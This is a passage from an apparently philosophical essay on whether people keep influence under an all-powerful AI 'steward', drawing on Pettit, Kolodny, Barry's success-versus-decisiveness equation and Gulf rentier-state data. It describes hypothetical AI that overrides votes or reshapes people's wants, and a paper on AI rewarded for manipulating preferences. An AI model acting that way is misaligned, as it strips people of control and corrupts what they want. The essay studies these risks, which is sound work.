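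Pettit could argue that a scattered crowd has no joint power until it organises. Simpson replies that Pettit needs scattered crowds to have this power, because he relies on the people's readiness to resist to keep the state in check. Either the people lack the power and the state dominates everybody, or they have it and dominate each individual.

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, answer with the case of a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two people living nearby would be strong enough to overpower her. But even if two of them wanted to, they couldn't do it together unless each knew that the other was willing and both knew of a plan, such as a time and place to meet. In a healthy society, even asking is risky. Until they meet these conditions, they might *become* able to attack her but aren't able to yet, so they don't dominate her. By contrast,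 white customers in a café in the American South in the early twentieth century each knew that the rest would help throw out a Black customer, so they dominated that customer even if they did nothing. Citizens can likewise hold a government in check if they know that others will back anyone who protests against abuse.

The reply works well for the jogger but less well for the three masters. Lovett and Pettit accept that the slave may have good reason to fear masters who could so easily reach an agreement, but they insist that this is a fear of future domination. A slave who still has to please three masters is an odd example of someone whom nobody dominates. In *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, Moen concludes that republican freedom might be possible, but that its requirement of protection is too vague to settle the question.

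None of this helps the steward, which is a single agent and needs no accomplice. But Lovett and Pettit's conditions are relevant to the revocable steward. Lovett and Pettit warn that citizens may fail to meet these conditions in an apathetic democracy, where people bought off with "bread and circuses" would not join a protest. People living in great comfort might keep the legal right to dismiss the steward while each doubted that anyone else would turn out to enforce it.

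Simpson's own solution is to drop the demand for external checks and accept that freedom depends partly on other people's virtue. Simpson points out the awkward consequence that if inner restraint were enough for freedom, the kindly master's slave would be free. The subjects of a reliably kind steward would presumably be free too. One could reply that the steward poses a greater risk, since it would only have to change its mind, whereas thousands of neighbours would have to turn against you at once. But the complaint about domination was supposed to hold however small the risk.

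### Can an AI be anyone's superior?

Niko Kolodny, another critic of Pettit, explains the complaint about masters differently. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he objects that republicans treat a mere possibility of mistreatment as an injury. Pettit answers by distinguishing two kinds of possibility. It may be possible *for* an existing agent to interfere with you, which is a fact about its present power, or merely possible *that* such an agent will come to exist. The citizens in the country with the bridge face the first kind, while someone who fears that an AI company will one day build a steward faces only the second.

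Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, describes worries about domination as an "unstable amalgam" of a wish for protection against invasion and an objection to social hierarchy. The hierarchy is a matter of status, and Kolodny holds that only natural individuals can be superior or inferior to one another, so ranking a person below a corporation or a state would be a category mistake.

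Kolodny makes these claims about collective bodies. If they extend to an AI, and the steward isn't the kind of thing that can be anyone's superior, then it takes away no one's status. It might even improve matters, because everyone would be equally powerless and no human being would give orders to another. A preference-following steward doesn't invade anyone's life either, so neither half of the amalgam would remain. This may be the best support a welfarist could get from a non-welfarist philosopher. The argument would not cover Tegmark's enslaved god if a dozen people gave it orders, since they would be everyone else's superiors.

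However, a steward probably does not belong with states and corporations. According to Pettit, Kolodny thinks a difference in power becomes subordination when, among other things, the weaker party feels afraid, or grateful for kind treatment. People could easily feel both towards an AI that talked to them every day. The AI's power would also lack most of the features that Kolodny thinks can make a hierarchy tolerable. Icardi, in *Relations of Inferiority*, gives the example of a student, who may be a teacher's inferior for a time without having any grievance. The student can leave, and the teacher has authority only in the classroom.

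Pettit's best counterexample comes from Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which the law gives Torvald great power over his wife, Nora. Pettit argues that if inferiority were the whole problem, it would be solved if Torvald were entirely well disposed to Nora and perhaps regretted his power. Most readers will feel that Nora would still have a complaint. Sharp (2023), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, also questions whether Kolodny's account explains why hierarchies are objectionable in themselves.

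People usually describe the loss of status under an AI by comparing humans to pets. Banks, Musk and *the culture novels as a dystopia* have all made this comparison. It conflates depending on someone with having no say.

Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka distinguish welfare from influence in *Zoopolis* (2011), a book of political theory about animals. They argue that domesticated animals should count as fellow citizens. Animals can't follow a political argument, but they express preferences, and people who know an animal well can learn to interpret what it wants and act on it. Donaldson and Kymlicka draw on work about people with severe intellectual disabilities, who often exercise their agency through others they trust. Everyone depends on others to some degree, and dependence does not by itself disqualify anyone from taking part in shared decisions.

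A dog that hates the kennels influences its family's holiday if the family changes its plans as a result, but not if the family sympathises and leaves as planned. The Labrador comparison therefore shows that people under a steward are dependent, which nobody denied, but not whether they have a say. Even a dog whose family always listens relies on the family's good nature. Donaldson and Kymlicka want political institutions that oblige people to listen to animals, but no one could impose such institutions on a steward whose power is final.

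### When there is nothing left to do

In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky also argues that the Minds, the AIs in Banks's Culture, would be a problem even if they meant perfectly well and never manipulated anyone. He asks readers to imagine the same wealth, health and freedom without any Minds to "usurp the role of main character", and expects them to prefer that world.

Banks writes that the Culture justifies its pleasant existence by its good works among less fortunate civilisations. Yudkowsky points out that the Minds could do those works better and faster, so the humans who take part have roles only for the sake of having them. "The humans need to be needed", and the Minds don't need them. The loss here is of meaning, and a person can suffer it without ever being overruled, as Underhill's daughter did when she gave up the violin.

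Yudkowsky suggests either keeping superintelligences out of the space where humans live their lives, or creating people who wouldn't mind their presence. A steward that shapes preferences could take the second option. This would remove the distress, but it is harder to say whether it would restore the meaning.

*Free to Optimize*, also by Yudkowsky, gives an example that separates helping people from steering them. An AI wants you to have at least $1,000,000. It correctly predicts that you will earn $999,750 by your own efforts, so it gives you $250. You seem to have done 99.975% of the work. But if you had been going to do nothing, the AI would have foreseen that and given you the full million. Write $e$ for what you earn. As long as the AI predicts $e$ correctly, you end up with

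$$\max(e,\ 1{,}000{,}000),$$

which is exactly a million for any $e$ below that figure. A second AI gives everyone a flat million and leaves them to it, so that you end up with $1{,}000{,}000 + e$. Its gift is 4,000 times as large, yet every dollar you earn makes you a dollar richer. The more generous AI interferes less with the connection between what you do and what you get.

This loss of meaning is close to a loss of influence, because the outcome no longer depends on what people do. Yudkowsky tentatively proposes a world with better rules that stay fixed and that people can understand. People could then plan around those rules as they do with gravity, when they learn how it works and build aeroplanes accordingly instead of praying for a safe flight. A steward that abolished malaria and then left people to plan around stable laws would take less from them than one that adjusted every outcome.

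Some writers think people keep more than this suggests. *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do* argues that your decisions remain yours even if a superintelligence can simulate you, unless it manipulates you or changes you into something else. That seems right about decisions. The councillor who cast the deciding vote for the northern site really did decide how to vote, but the bridge didn't depend on that vote.

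### Experience machines and the price of control

Yudkowsky insists that people can want to actually steer their lives, and not only to believe that they do. The philosopher Robert Nozick made a similar point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes in your brain, convinced that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them.

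People might refuse simply because they prefer the life they already have. Felipe De Brigard tested this in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by asking students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, by mistake, and could now leave. When they were told nothing about their real life, 46% chose to stay. That rose to 87% when they were told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison. When they were told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, they split evenly.

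Nearly all of the students should have left if they cared only about reality, and they should have been keen on Monaco if they cared only about pleasant experiences. Attachment to the familiar seems to explain much of how they answered in both directions, but not all of it, since about half would have given up the only life they knew for a real one they knew nothing about.

Unlike in an experience machine, the friends and the bridge in a steward's country are real, and only the people's part in siting the bridge is an illusion. But the surveys suggest that people who had not yet handed over power would tend to say no to living under a steward, like most of the Americans in the Blue Rose poll. Their grandchildren, who had known nothing else, might well want to keep it. Neither answer would show how much influence was worth.

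*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), by Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz, reports an experiment that used real money to measure what people will give up for control. One participant could keep the right to make decisions about a project or delegate it to a partner, and whoever held the right also chose how much costly effort to put into the project. The first participant stated the minimum effort they would require from the partner before delegating. At that minimum, keeping control and delegating should have been equally attractive. The researchers later presented the two resulting gambles as lotteries with no decision rights attached, and measured how much guaranteed money the same participant considered each one worth. Someone who cared only about money would have valued both equally. On average, participants valued the delegation lottery 16.7% more, which means they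 had been turning down better gambles to stay in charge.

David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler used a simpler design in *The Control Premium* (2014). Participants chose whether to bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. The researchers also asked participants to estimate each person's chance of answering correctly, so that they could distinguish overconfidence from a preference for control. Given those estimates, people seeking only to maximise their earnings would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time. Participants did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant would sacrifice between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to keep control.

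These experiments are good evidence that people value some control for its own sake, but weak evidence about whether they value having a say in how society is run. Each participant made a small private choice that settled their own payment, whereas a citizen's vote on the budget has almost no effect on a decision that concerns everyone. One person might pay to answer their own quiz question and be glad never to think about the budget again, while another might happily let a friend order dinner but go to prison for the right to vote. A limit-setting steward would take away only choices unlike those in the laboratory and leave people nearly all the choices that resemble them.

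The amounts are also modest. Someone who gives up 15% of their earnings for control has put a price on it, and a steward that doubled everyone's income would be offering far more. That might mean the welfarist is right, or only that people will sell things they ought to keep. A steward that shaped people's preferences could lower that price to zero, and few people would take that as proof that control had been worthless.

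A disempowerment measure can't settle this dispute and doesn't have to. Arneson and Pettit could agree that the council's vote made no difference to where the bridge went, and accept a measurement showing a complete loss of influence, while still disagreeing about whether anyone should mind that loss.

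## Do people have influence if the steward gives them what they want?

The council voted for the northern site, and the steward built the bridge there. The steward would have built it there anyway, but someone who checked only whether the council got its way would miss this.

In 1980 the political theorist Brian Barry published a two-part article asking "Is it better to be powerful or lucky?" For Barry, power is a person's ability to change outcomes in the direction they desire. Luck is "the probability of getting what you want without trying", a definition that Lukes and Haglund (2005) quote in *Power and Luck*. If Mexico's interests match those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do, Mexico will get its way more often, but that makes it luckier than Costa Rica, not more powerful.

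Barry's idea fits into one equation:

$$\text{success} = \text{decisiveness} + \text{luck}.$$

*Success* is the probability that the outcome is the one a person favours, whatever brought it about. *Decisiveness* is the probability that the person's choice changes the outcome. *Luck* is the probability that they get the outcome they favour although their choice wasn't needed for it. *Assessing success and decisiveness in voting situations* (Laruelle and Valenciano, 2005) points out that calculating these probabilities requires knowing both the voting rule and how people are likely to vote. *Success versus decisiveness* (2004) shows that success equals decisiveness plus luck for any voting rule and any pattern of voting, because whenever a voter gets the result they voted for, their vote either was needed or wasn't. The paper suggests that "irrelevance" might be a better name for luck. That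 name would suit the steward's subjects better, because they get good results reliably and not by chance.

### Three voters and a steward

Suppose three people choose between two options by majority vote. One option is better for all of them, but people make mistakes, so each independently favours it with probability 0.9 and votes accordingly. The better option wins if all three vote for it or if exactly two do:

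$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972.$$

Call one of the voters Ana. Her vote changes the outcome only if the other two disagree with each other, which can happen in two ways, so her decisiveness is

$$2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18.$$

She gets her way if at least one of the others votes with her. When she favours the better option, the chance of that is $1 - 0.1^2 = 0.99$. When she favours the worse one, it is $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. Her success is therefore

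$$0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.19 = 0.891 + 0.019 = 0.91.$$

Her luck is the chance that both others agree with her, in which case she would have got her way even if she had voted against it. This chance is $0.9^3 + 0.1^3 = 0.73$, and $0.18 + 0.73 = 0.91$, as the equation requires.

Now suppose a steward takes over and always picks the better option. Ana favours that option with probability 0.90, so her success is 0.90. Her vote never changes the outcome, so her decisiveness is 0 and all of her success is luck.

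| | Better option wins | Ana's success | Ana's decisiveness | Ana's luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.972 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Steward that always picks the better option | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |

The steward has taken away all of Ana's decisiveness, but her success has fallen by only one percentage point. A survey that asked people how often things turned out as they wanted would need thousands of respondents to detect a drop that small.

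The gap shrinks as people agree with the steward more often. If each voter favours the better option with probability $p$, Ana's success is $1 - p + p^2$ under majority vote and $p$ under the steward, a difference of $(1-p)^2$. When $p$ is 0.5, her success drops from 0.75 to 0.5. When $p$ is 0.99, it drops by only 0.0001. A measure based on success is therefore worst at detecting a steward that people nearly always agree with.

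Specialists in voting power have sometimes treated success and decisiveness as the same thing, because many of their standard formulas assume that every pattern of votes is equally likely, as if each voter tossed a coin. On that assumption, twice a voter's success always equals one plus their decisiveness. With three coin-tossing voters, both quantities are 1.5. *Success versus decisiveness* proves that this relation holds for every voting rule only if the votes are coin tosses, and quotes two specialists who had called the concepts "virtually identical". In Ana's case, twice her success is 1.82, while one plus her decisiveness is 1.18. *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems* (2017) finds that success and decisiveness can move in opposite directions. When voters tend to lean the same way, they succeed more often than coin-tossers but are decisive less often.

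Success can still measure influence if we calculate it separately for people who agree with the steward and people who disagree. When Ana favours the worse option, she gets it 19% of the time under majority vote but never under the steward.

Decisiveness has a different weakness, which is that every member of a group can score zero even when the group has a great deal of influence. Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, imagine 2,000,001 white voters who always vote for white supremacy and 1,000,000 black voters who always vote against it. Nobody ever casts a decisive vote, so every individual scores zero, even though the white voters as a group decide everything. Abizadeh and Vetta (2024), in *A recursive measure of voting power that satisfies reasonable postulates*, propose a measure that doesn't rely on full decisiveness. In an earlier version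 by Abizadeh, which Ingham and Kolodny describe, a vote in an electorate of five scores 1 if it is one of three winning votes, 3/4 if it is one of four, 3/5 if it is one of five, and nothing if it loses. Anyone who applied these scores to a country with a steward would have to avoid crediting voters for "winning" when the steward would have done the same thing anyway.

Human influence concerns what people do collectively, so a simpler measure may be how many of them would have to vote differently to change the result. With three voters and majority rule, one or two would have to. Under the steward, the result would stay the same even if all three changed their votes.

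### What people want and what they do

Another steward could learn from the three voters' conversations which option each of them wants, ignore their ballots, and carry out whatever at least two of them want. The better option then wins 97.2% of the time and Ana's success is 0.91, both the same as under majority vote. Her ballot makes no difference, but if she had wanted the other option, the outcome would have been different 18% of the time.

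An outcome can depend on people in three ways. It depends on what they *want* if different wants would have changed it, by any route. It depends on what they *do* if different actions would have changed it, even with the same wants. It depends on what they do *when the steward disagrees* if their actions still determine the outcome when the steward is committed to a different one.

Outcomes can depend on what people want even when those people do nothing. Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, discusses an example from the economist Amartya Sen in which doctors think a treatment would improve an unconscious patient's chances of recovery, but withhold it because the patient would not have wanted it. Sen holds that this serves the patient's liberty, although the patient chooses nothing at the time. Pettit agrees, but adds that for this to count as liberty, people must get what they prefer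 *because* they prefer it.

A steward's policies can match what people want without depending on it, and the two are easy to confuse. Ingham and Kolodny describe a man, Jones, who prays for rain on exactly those mornings when the newspaper forecasts it. Rain usually follows, but Jones has no power over the weather, because it would have rained just as much without his prayers. They conclude that we should test a person's power by imagining them acting differently while everything that happened beforehand stays the same. Voters and a steward who read the same reports about a river may agree about bridges for decades, even if the votes have no effect on the steward's decisions. Any study that compares public opinion with policy has to deal with this problem.

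The same rule can mislead if we apply it to wants on the wrong date. Suppose the steward chose the northern site a year ago because it foresaw that the council would want it there. If the councillors had changed their minds on the morning of the vote, the site would have stayed the same. But if they had been inclined to prefer the south, the steward would have foreseen that and built there. Their wants therefore influenced the outcome a year before the vote. Nagel (1968), in *Some questions about the concept of power*, raised a similar problem for the political scientist Robert Dahl, who had suggested that power requires a positive action by the person who holds it. This requirement leaves out the influence people have when others anticipate how they will react.

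The five kinds of steward preserve different kinds of dependence.

| Steward | Do outcomes depend on what people want? | On what they do? | On what they do when the steward disagrees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-following | Yes | Yes, if it goes by votes and requests; no, if it reads their wants directly | No |
| Welfare-directed | Partly, because satisfaction is part of welfare | Only where it considers their choices harmless | No |
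| Preference-shaping | Yes, but it supplies the wants | Yes, if it leaves decisions to them | No |
| Limit-setting | Yes, in private and local matters | Yes, in private and local matters | No |
| Revocable | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The welfare-directed steward might give a swimming pool to a town of keen swimmers, because they would enjoy it, but refuse cigarettes to a town of keen smokers. Someone who saw only the pool would think the steward did whatever people wanted.

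### Is a steward's obedience enough?

Under a steward that follows people's preferences, what people want affects nearly everything that happens, but they could not stop the steward if it refused them. Whether they have influence depends on which of these facts we think matters.

Sen's work provides the best argument that people would have influence under such a steward. Alkire (2008), in *Concepts and Measures of Agency*, explains that Sen distinguishes control, in which people make the choices and run the procedures themselves, from *effective power*, which people have when results are "in line with what we would have chosen and because of it", no matter who carries them out. Sen thinks we may often have to judge effective power for whole groups, because no single person decides many things in social life. On this view, citizens under a preference-following steward might have more power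 than citizens have now, since elected governments often fail to do what most people want. Alkire notes that existing measures of agency in development research concentrate on control. If Sen is right, these measures could show a total loss of influence in a country where the public's wishes determined everything.

Gilabert, in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, defines power as the extent to which agents can voluntarily determine whether an outcome occurs. People can vote or make a request voluntarily, but they usually can't decide what to want. By this definition, they would have some power under a steward that follows their votes but none under one that reads their minds and acts on what they want, even if both stewards always did the same things.

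The political scientist Keith Dowding, who developed Barry's ideas, would say that people have no power under either steward. Dowding defines a person's power as their probability of getting what they want, if they act, across all the ways everyone else's preferences might vary. If "everyone else" includes the steward, we have to consider cases where its preferences differ from people's, and in those cases people lose. Dowding calls people who get what they want without having to act, because of how their society works, "systematically lucky". We can tell them from powerful people by whether they can respond when someone challenges their interests.

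Lukes and Haglund object that luck cannot plausibly be the whole explanation when outcomes match people's interests year after year. Dowding's example is capitalists, who rarely need to fight for policies that suit them. Lukes and Haglund reply that a government's chances of re-election depend heavily on how businesses behave, so capitalists put pressure on politicians just by carrying on as usual. This is a good objection about capitalists, but it doesn't apply to the steward's subjects. The steward doesn't need their work, taxes or votes, so their ordinary behaviour puts no pressure on it. They keep getting what they want only because the steward wants them to.

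According to Pettit, a person is free to choose between A and B only if they would get whichever one they preferred and this didn't depend on anybody's goodwill. A welfare-directed steward fails the first requirement, because it gives people what they prefer only when that is good for them. A preference-following steward meets the first requirement but not the second. Pettit is writing about freedom, and the second requirement is the republican demand for non-domination.

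Lukes and Haglund believe that every definition of power depends on moral and political views, so a neutral answer may be impossible. By the definition of human influence used here, people still have influence under a preference-following steward that obeys votes, because what happens in the country would change if they voted differently. But they have no way to keep that influence. A disempowerment measure could reasonably show no present loss in such a country, provided its users know that it cannot show how secure people's influence is. It would be a mistake for the measure to show no loss in a country with a welfare-directed steward.

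### Wants that the steward supplied

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster called preferences of this kind *adaptive*. People stop wanting what they can't have, usually without noticing, and nobody needs to manipulate them for this to happen. If a welfare-directed steward ignored every vote about bridges, the councillors might gradually lose interest in bridges, and the steward would then no longer be overruling anyone.

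Satisfaction is a poor guide in such cases. In *Freedom of Choice*, Sen (1987) considers a disabled person who cannot move about freely, but has become resigned to this and takes pleasure in small mercies. A measure of happiness or fulfilled desires will not adequately reflect what this person lacks. Sen finds a related gap in standard economic theory, which treats consumers as no worse off if they lose every option except the one they would have chosen. By that reasoning, once people had come to prefer a steward's plans, the steward could abolish all the alternatives without making anyone worse off. Pettit argues that this is absurd, because if people could become free by adjusting their preferences, prisoners could free themselves by learning to like prison.

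A preference-shaping steward adjusts people's preferences for them. Suppose it wants an option that each of the three voters would favour with probability 0.2 if left alone. Without persuasion, that option would win a majority vote about 10% of the time. The steward spends a few years persuading the voters until each favours the option with probability 0.99, and then lets them vote. It counts the ballots honestly and would accept defeat.

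| | Steward's option wins | Each voter's success | Each voter's decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before persuasion | 0.104 | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| After persuasion | 0.9997 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Success has gone up and decisiveness has gone down, but decisiveness would also have gone down if the voters had reached agreement by themselves. Ingham and Kolodny ask what would have happened if the past were the same but all three had voted the other way. The steward's option would have lost, so the voters have full collective influence on the day of the vote.

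In an example from Ingham and Kolodny, a boss threatens to fire anyone who votes for a union, and nobody votes for it. They deny that an individual worker has the power, together with the others, to get the union approved, but they don't deny that the workers *as a group* have the power to approve it. The group does have this power, yet the boss still determines the result. A preference-shaping steward uses persuasion instead of fear. To see its role, we have to vary what the *steward* wants. If the steward had wanted the other option, the voters would have come to want it too, and that option would have won.

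Parents, schools, advertisers and politicians all shape what people want. Lukes and Haglund mention a campaign to repeal the American tax on large inheritances, which Republicans often presented as help for small farmers, although farms made up a tiny percentage of the assets taxed. If votes based on shaped wants don't count as influence, people may have had much less influence all along than we usually suppose. This is a serious objection, but when many people pull each other's wants in different directions, no one person's aims predict where the country will go. If a single steward sets everyone's wants, its aims predict the country's direction almost perfectly, and the wants people would have had if left alone don't predict it at all.

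A steward might also shape people's wants without planning to. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that existing methods for aligning AI assume people's preferences stay fixed, although preferences change and an AI may help change them. The paper extends the Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step for rewards, so that the preferences that determine the reward can change, including through the AI's actions. An AI trained to satisfy people's preferences, as a steward might be, may then receive a reward for altering those preferences in ways people wouldn't really want.

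It is hard to specify what such a system should do instead. If it serves only the wants people start with, it may stop them from outgrowing those wants. If it serves the wants they end up with, it has an incentive to make people easy to please. The paper compares eight ways of defining alignment when preferences change and finds that each either tends to permit undesirable influence or is too cautious. Anyone designing a disempowerment measure that relies on people's wants faces a similar choice about which wants to use.

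### One free vote, sixty years ago

The public might vote a steward into power in an open and fair referendum, knowing that nobody could ever dismiss it. Sixty years later, the steward might build a bridge that the town doesn't want.

One could say that people still have influence, since the steward is there only because the country voted for it. People often commit themselves in advance. Pettit allows that someone's preferences can control what others do when those others follow the person's past instructions. A clear example seems to be an unconscious patient who signed a refusal of treatment last year. The referendum may also have been the largest exercise of influence in the country's history.

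But the patient is unconscious and can't form a new view, whereas the town is full of people who object to the bridge. Most of them were born after the referendum. Sen's test for a group's effective power depends on what all or nearly all of its members would have chosen, and these people would not have chosen the bridge.

It is also unclear how much the original voters decided. They settled whether the country would have a steward, but not where a bridge would go sixty years later. If they had written into the steward's charter that no village school could ever close, each surviving school would be a result of their vote. But when they neither specified nor foresaw an outcome, their vote made it possible by putting the steward in charge and did not determine what it would be.

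Theories of representation face a milder version of this problem. Kolodny argues that a representative democracy can avoid making some people inferior to others if citizens retain enough control over decisions. Bistagnino (2025) objects that this overlooks kinds of representation that aren't based on keeping promises. For example, a "gyroscopic" representative acts on their own judgment, and voters choose them because they trust it. The steward's supporters might say that they chose it for the same reason. But voters can normally replace a gyroscopic representative whose judgment turns out to be wrong, and the steward faces no further elections. This also means it can't be an "anticipatory" representative, who tries to please voters at the next election.

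Influence is best measured at particular times, because people had a great deal of it on the day of the referendum and have had almost none since. An average over the sixty years might show modest influence throughout, which would be wrong for every year.

### A right of dismissal that nobody can use

People can legally dismiss a revocable steward at any time by a simple majority. But they have never done so, and after several generations nobody remembers how to run a hospital or a power grid.

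They may have influence even if they have never used the right. Pettit describes a kind of *virtual control*, in which people leave an arrangement alone because it gives them what they want, but would change it if it stopped doing so. Those in charge may guess what people want, knowing that they will lose their jobs if they guess badly. A steward in that position could serve people faithfully for a century without their ever voting on whether to keep it.

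People also don't have to know as much as the steward to influence it. *Ideologues or Pragmatists* (2023) models a voter who tries to control a politician with more expertise. If the politician is an ideologue, a voter who uses a particular voting rule can make them comply just as often as a fully informed voter could. So voters who know little about policy can still control at least some kinds of politician, as long as they can recognise when they should vote someone out.

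People could also lose the ability to tell good government from bad, and dismiss or keep the steward on the basis of rumours. Their decision would greatly affect the country's future, but that future would hardly depend on what they want. This isn't power by Barry's definition, because they can't change outcomes in the direction they desire. It is human influence, though, if that literally means the difference people's actions make. A measure that gave such a country a high score would be accurate in that sense, but the score would be little evidence of whether people could direct the country towards what they want.

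Alternatively, people might judge the steward well but be unable to manage without it. Sen quotes the economist Frank Knight, who complained that the freedom to do something is meaningless to a person who lacks the means. In this case, people lose influence gradually. They will dismiss the steward only if its disobedience is worse for them than life without it. Suppose that at first they could replace it with human officials and face only a few bad years. The steward could then get away with minor disobedience, but not with cancelling elections. Two generations later, dismissing it would mean no clean water, and people would tolerate almost anything to avoid that. The steward's freedom to ignore them would have grown every year without any change in the law.

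Researchers could look for this loss by asking people to use their right to dismiss the steward on a small scale. A district might run its own water supply for a month each year with the steward switched off. If the district copes, the right gives it some influence. If residents are afraid of the exercise and vote to cancel it, the steward can probably tell that they are unlikely to dismiss it, and the right gives them little influence.

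## Can welfare stay high once people no longer steer?

People under the steward stay healthy and comfortable because the scenario stipulates it. A sceptic could object that no real society would stay that way. Rulers look after people while they need them, so once people lose their influence, their welfare will eventually fall. Life expectancy might then be a decent measure of disempowerment after all, because it would fall too.

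### Why institutions look after people

This objection rests on Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment, in which institutions that can run without people lose their reasons to serve them. For now, the economy depends on people as both workers and customers. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. A coffee company has to please paying customers, most of whom have money because other companies need their work.

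States that depend on taxes gain when citizens are healthy and educated enough to earn. Their soldiers and police come from the population and may refuse to act against it, and even dictators have to worry about an uprising.

If AI systems took over this work one job at a time, most people would lose their wages, and the state would come to rely on taxes on AI companies' profits. Schools would no longer pay for themselves by producing taxpayers, and automated police would follow every order. People's treatment could then get worse even if nobody wished them harm, because the state would lose very little by neglecting them.

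Welfare may not decline straight away. Kulveit and colleagues describe a stage of "relative disempowerment", in which people may grow richer through investments or state payments while they control a shrinking share of the economy. Crime may fall and public services may improve. In the more extreme stage of "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet basic needs in an apparently wealthy economy, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues allow that some societies might not reach this point, and that the quality of life might never fall below today's level, but they would still consider the loss of control over resources enormous.

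State payments would protect people's incomes, but Kulveit and colleagues think they would also give the government economic leverage over its citizens. A government that relies on taxing its citizens has to keep them productive and cooperative. If it distributes the proceeds of AI instead, the citizens depend on the government for their income.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. If failing schools and courts slowed AI development, institutions might keep needing people for much longer.

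### Oil money and the intelligence curse

*Rentier states* are governments that get most of their money from something other than their citizens' work, usually oil. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) uses them to predict what AI will do. It argues that powerful organisations care about ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in money, and people can threaten their hold on power. Oil weakens the first reason, and AI could remove both. An oil state still needs people to staff its army and ministries, and it has some incentive to develop other industries because the oil will run out. A state with AI that could do all human work would have neither that need nor that incentive.

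Several Gulf monarchies have incomes close to those of rich democracies, so the two groups can be roughly compared. The figures below are for 2023 and come from UNDP's *Human Development Index and its components* (2025). The index combines life expectancy, schooling and income on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Income per head (2021 dollars, adjusted for prices) | Life expectancy | Human Development Index |
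|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 71,142 | 82.9 | 0.940 |
| United States | 73,650 | 79.3 | 0.938 |
| Saudi Arabia | 50,299 | 78.7 | 0.900 |
| South Korea | 49,726 | 84.3 | 0.937 |
| Qatar | 105,353 | 82.4 | 0.886 |
| Norway | 112,710 | 83.3 | 0.970 |

The political differences are much larger. V-Dem, a research project that scores democracy from experts' ratings, gave the United States 0.75 out of 1 on its liberal democracy index for 2024 and 0.57 for 2025. The three Gulf monarchies have scored about 0.1 or less in recent years, and Norway above 0.8. The Emirates and the United States are therefore close to a real matched pair, since human development is almost the same in both but people's political influence is very different.

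South Korea and Norway do better than Saudi Arabia and Qatar, as the sceptic would expect. Much of Qatar's gap with Norway comes from education. A Qatari child can expect 13.1 years of schooling and a Norwegian child 18.8, although both countries could easily pay for more. But none of the three Gulf monarchies, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the Emirates, has the low welfare that a simple version of the theory would predict. Welfare can evidently improve for three decades under rulers whom nobody can vote out. TRENDS MENA's *UAE ranks 1st regionally in UNDP's Human Development Report* reports that the Emirates' human development index rose from 0.728 in 1990 to 0.911 in 2021, while life expectancy rose by 6.8 years.

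*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) claims that most citizens of the oil states Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is hard to reconcile with Oman's life expectancy of 80.0 years, or with Saudi Arabia's figures.

The Gulf states are an imperfect test, however. They still need workers, many of them foreigners the state can send home, and UNDP's averages include these workers as well as citizens. Citizens often have government jobs whose salaries resemble a share of the oil money. According to *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026), most Gulf states employed more than 60% of their national workforce in the public sector in 2001, and the Emirates employed 90%.

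### Why Oman did well and Equatorial Guinea did not

Drago and Laine take a more revealing comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both very poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat then ruled each country for decades. Between 1995 and 2014, each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while a small group around the president kept the money.

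Eibl and Hertog think the difference depends on whether rulers fear a revolt. Where the threat is credible, as it was in Oman, rulers provide clinics and schools to win support. If so, Oman's good results fit the dependence theory, because its sultan needed people's consent even though he didn't need their taxes. Drago and Laine doubt that rulers with AI would still have this reason to be generous. Surveillance would let a state spot nearly every plot, and cheap armed drones could defeat an uprising. A regime that had won support through public services could also return to repression.

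The two rulers may also have wanted different things, and a comparison of two countries can't rule that out. This matters for the steward, which would treat people well only because it wanted to.

Norway shows that oil money need not lead to neglect. Drago and Laine credit its good government, which was already democratic and fairly free of corruption when it found oil. They suggest watching the sources of government revenue for signs that the intelligence curse has begun. But they report that oil provides about 30% of Norway's state revenue and mining about a third of the Democratic Republic of the Congo's. Norway scores 0.970 on UNDP's index and the Congo 0.522, so the share of revenue that comes from resources would be a poor guide without information about who controls that revenue.

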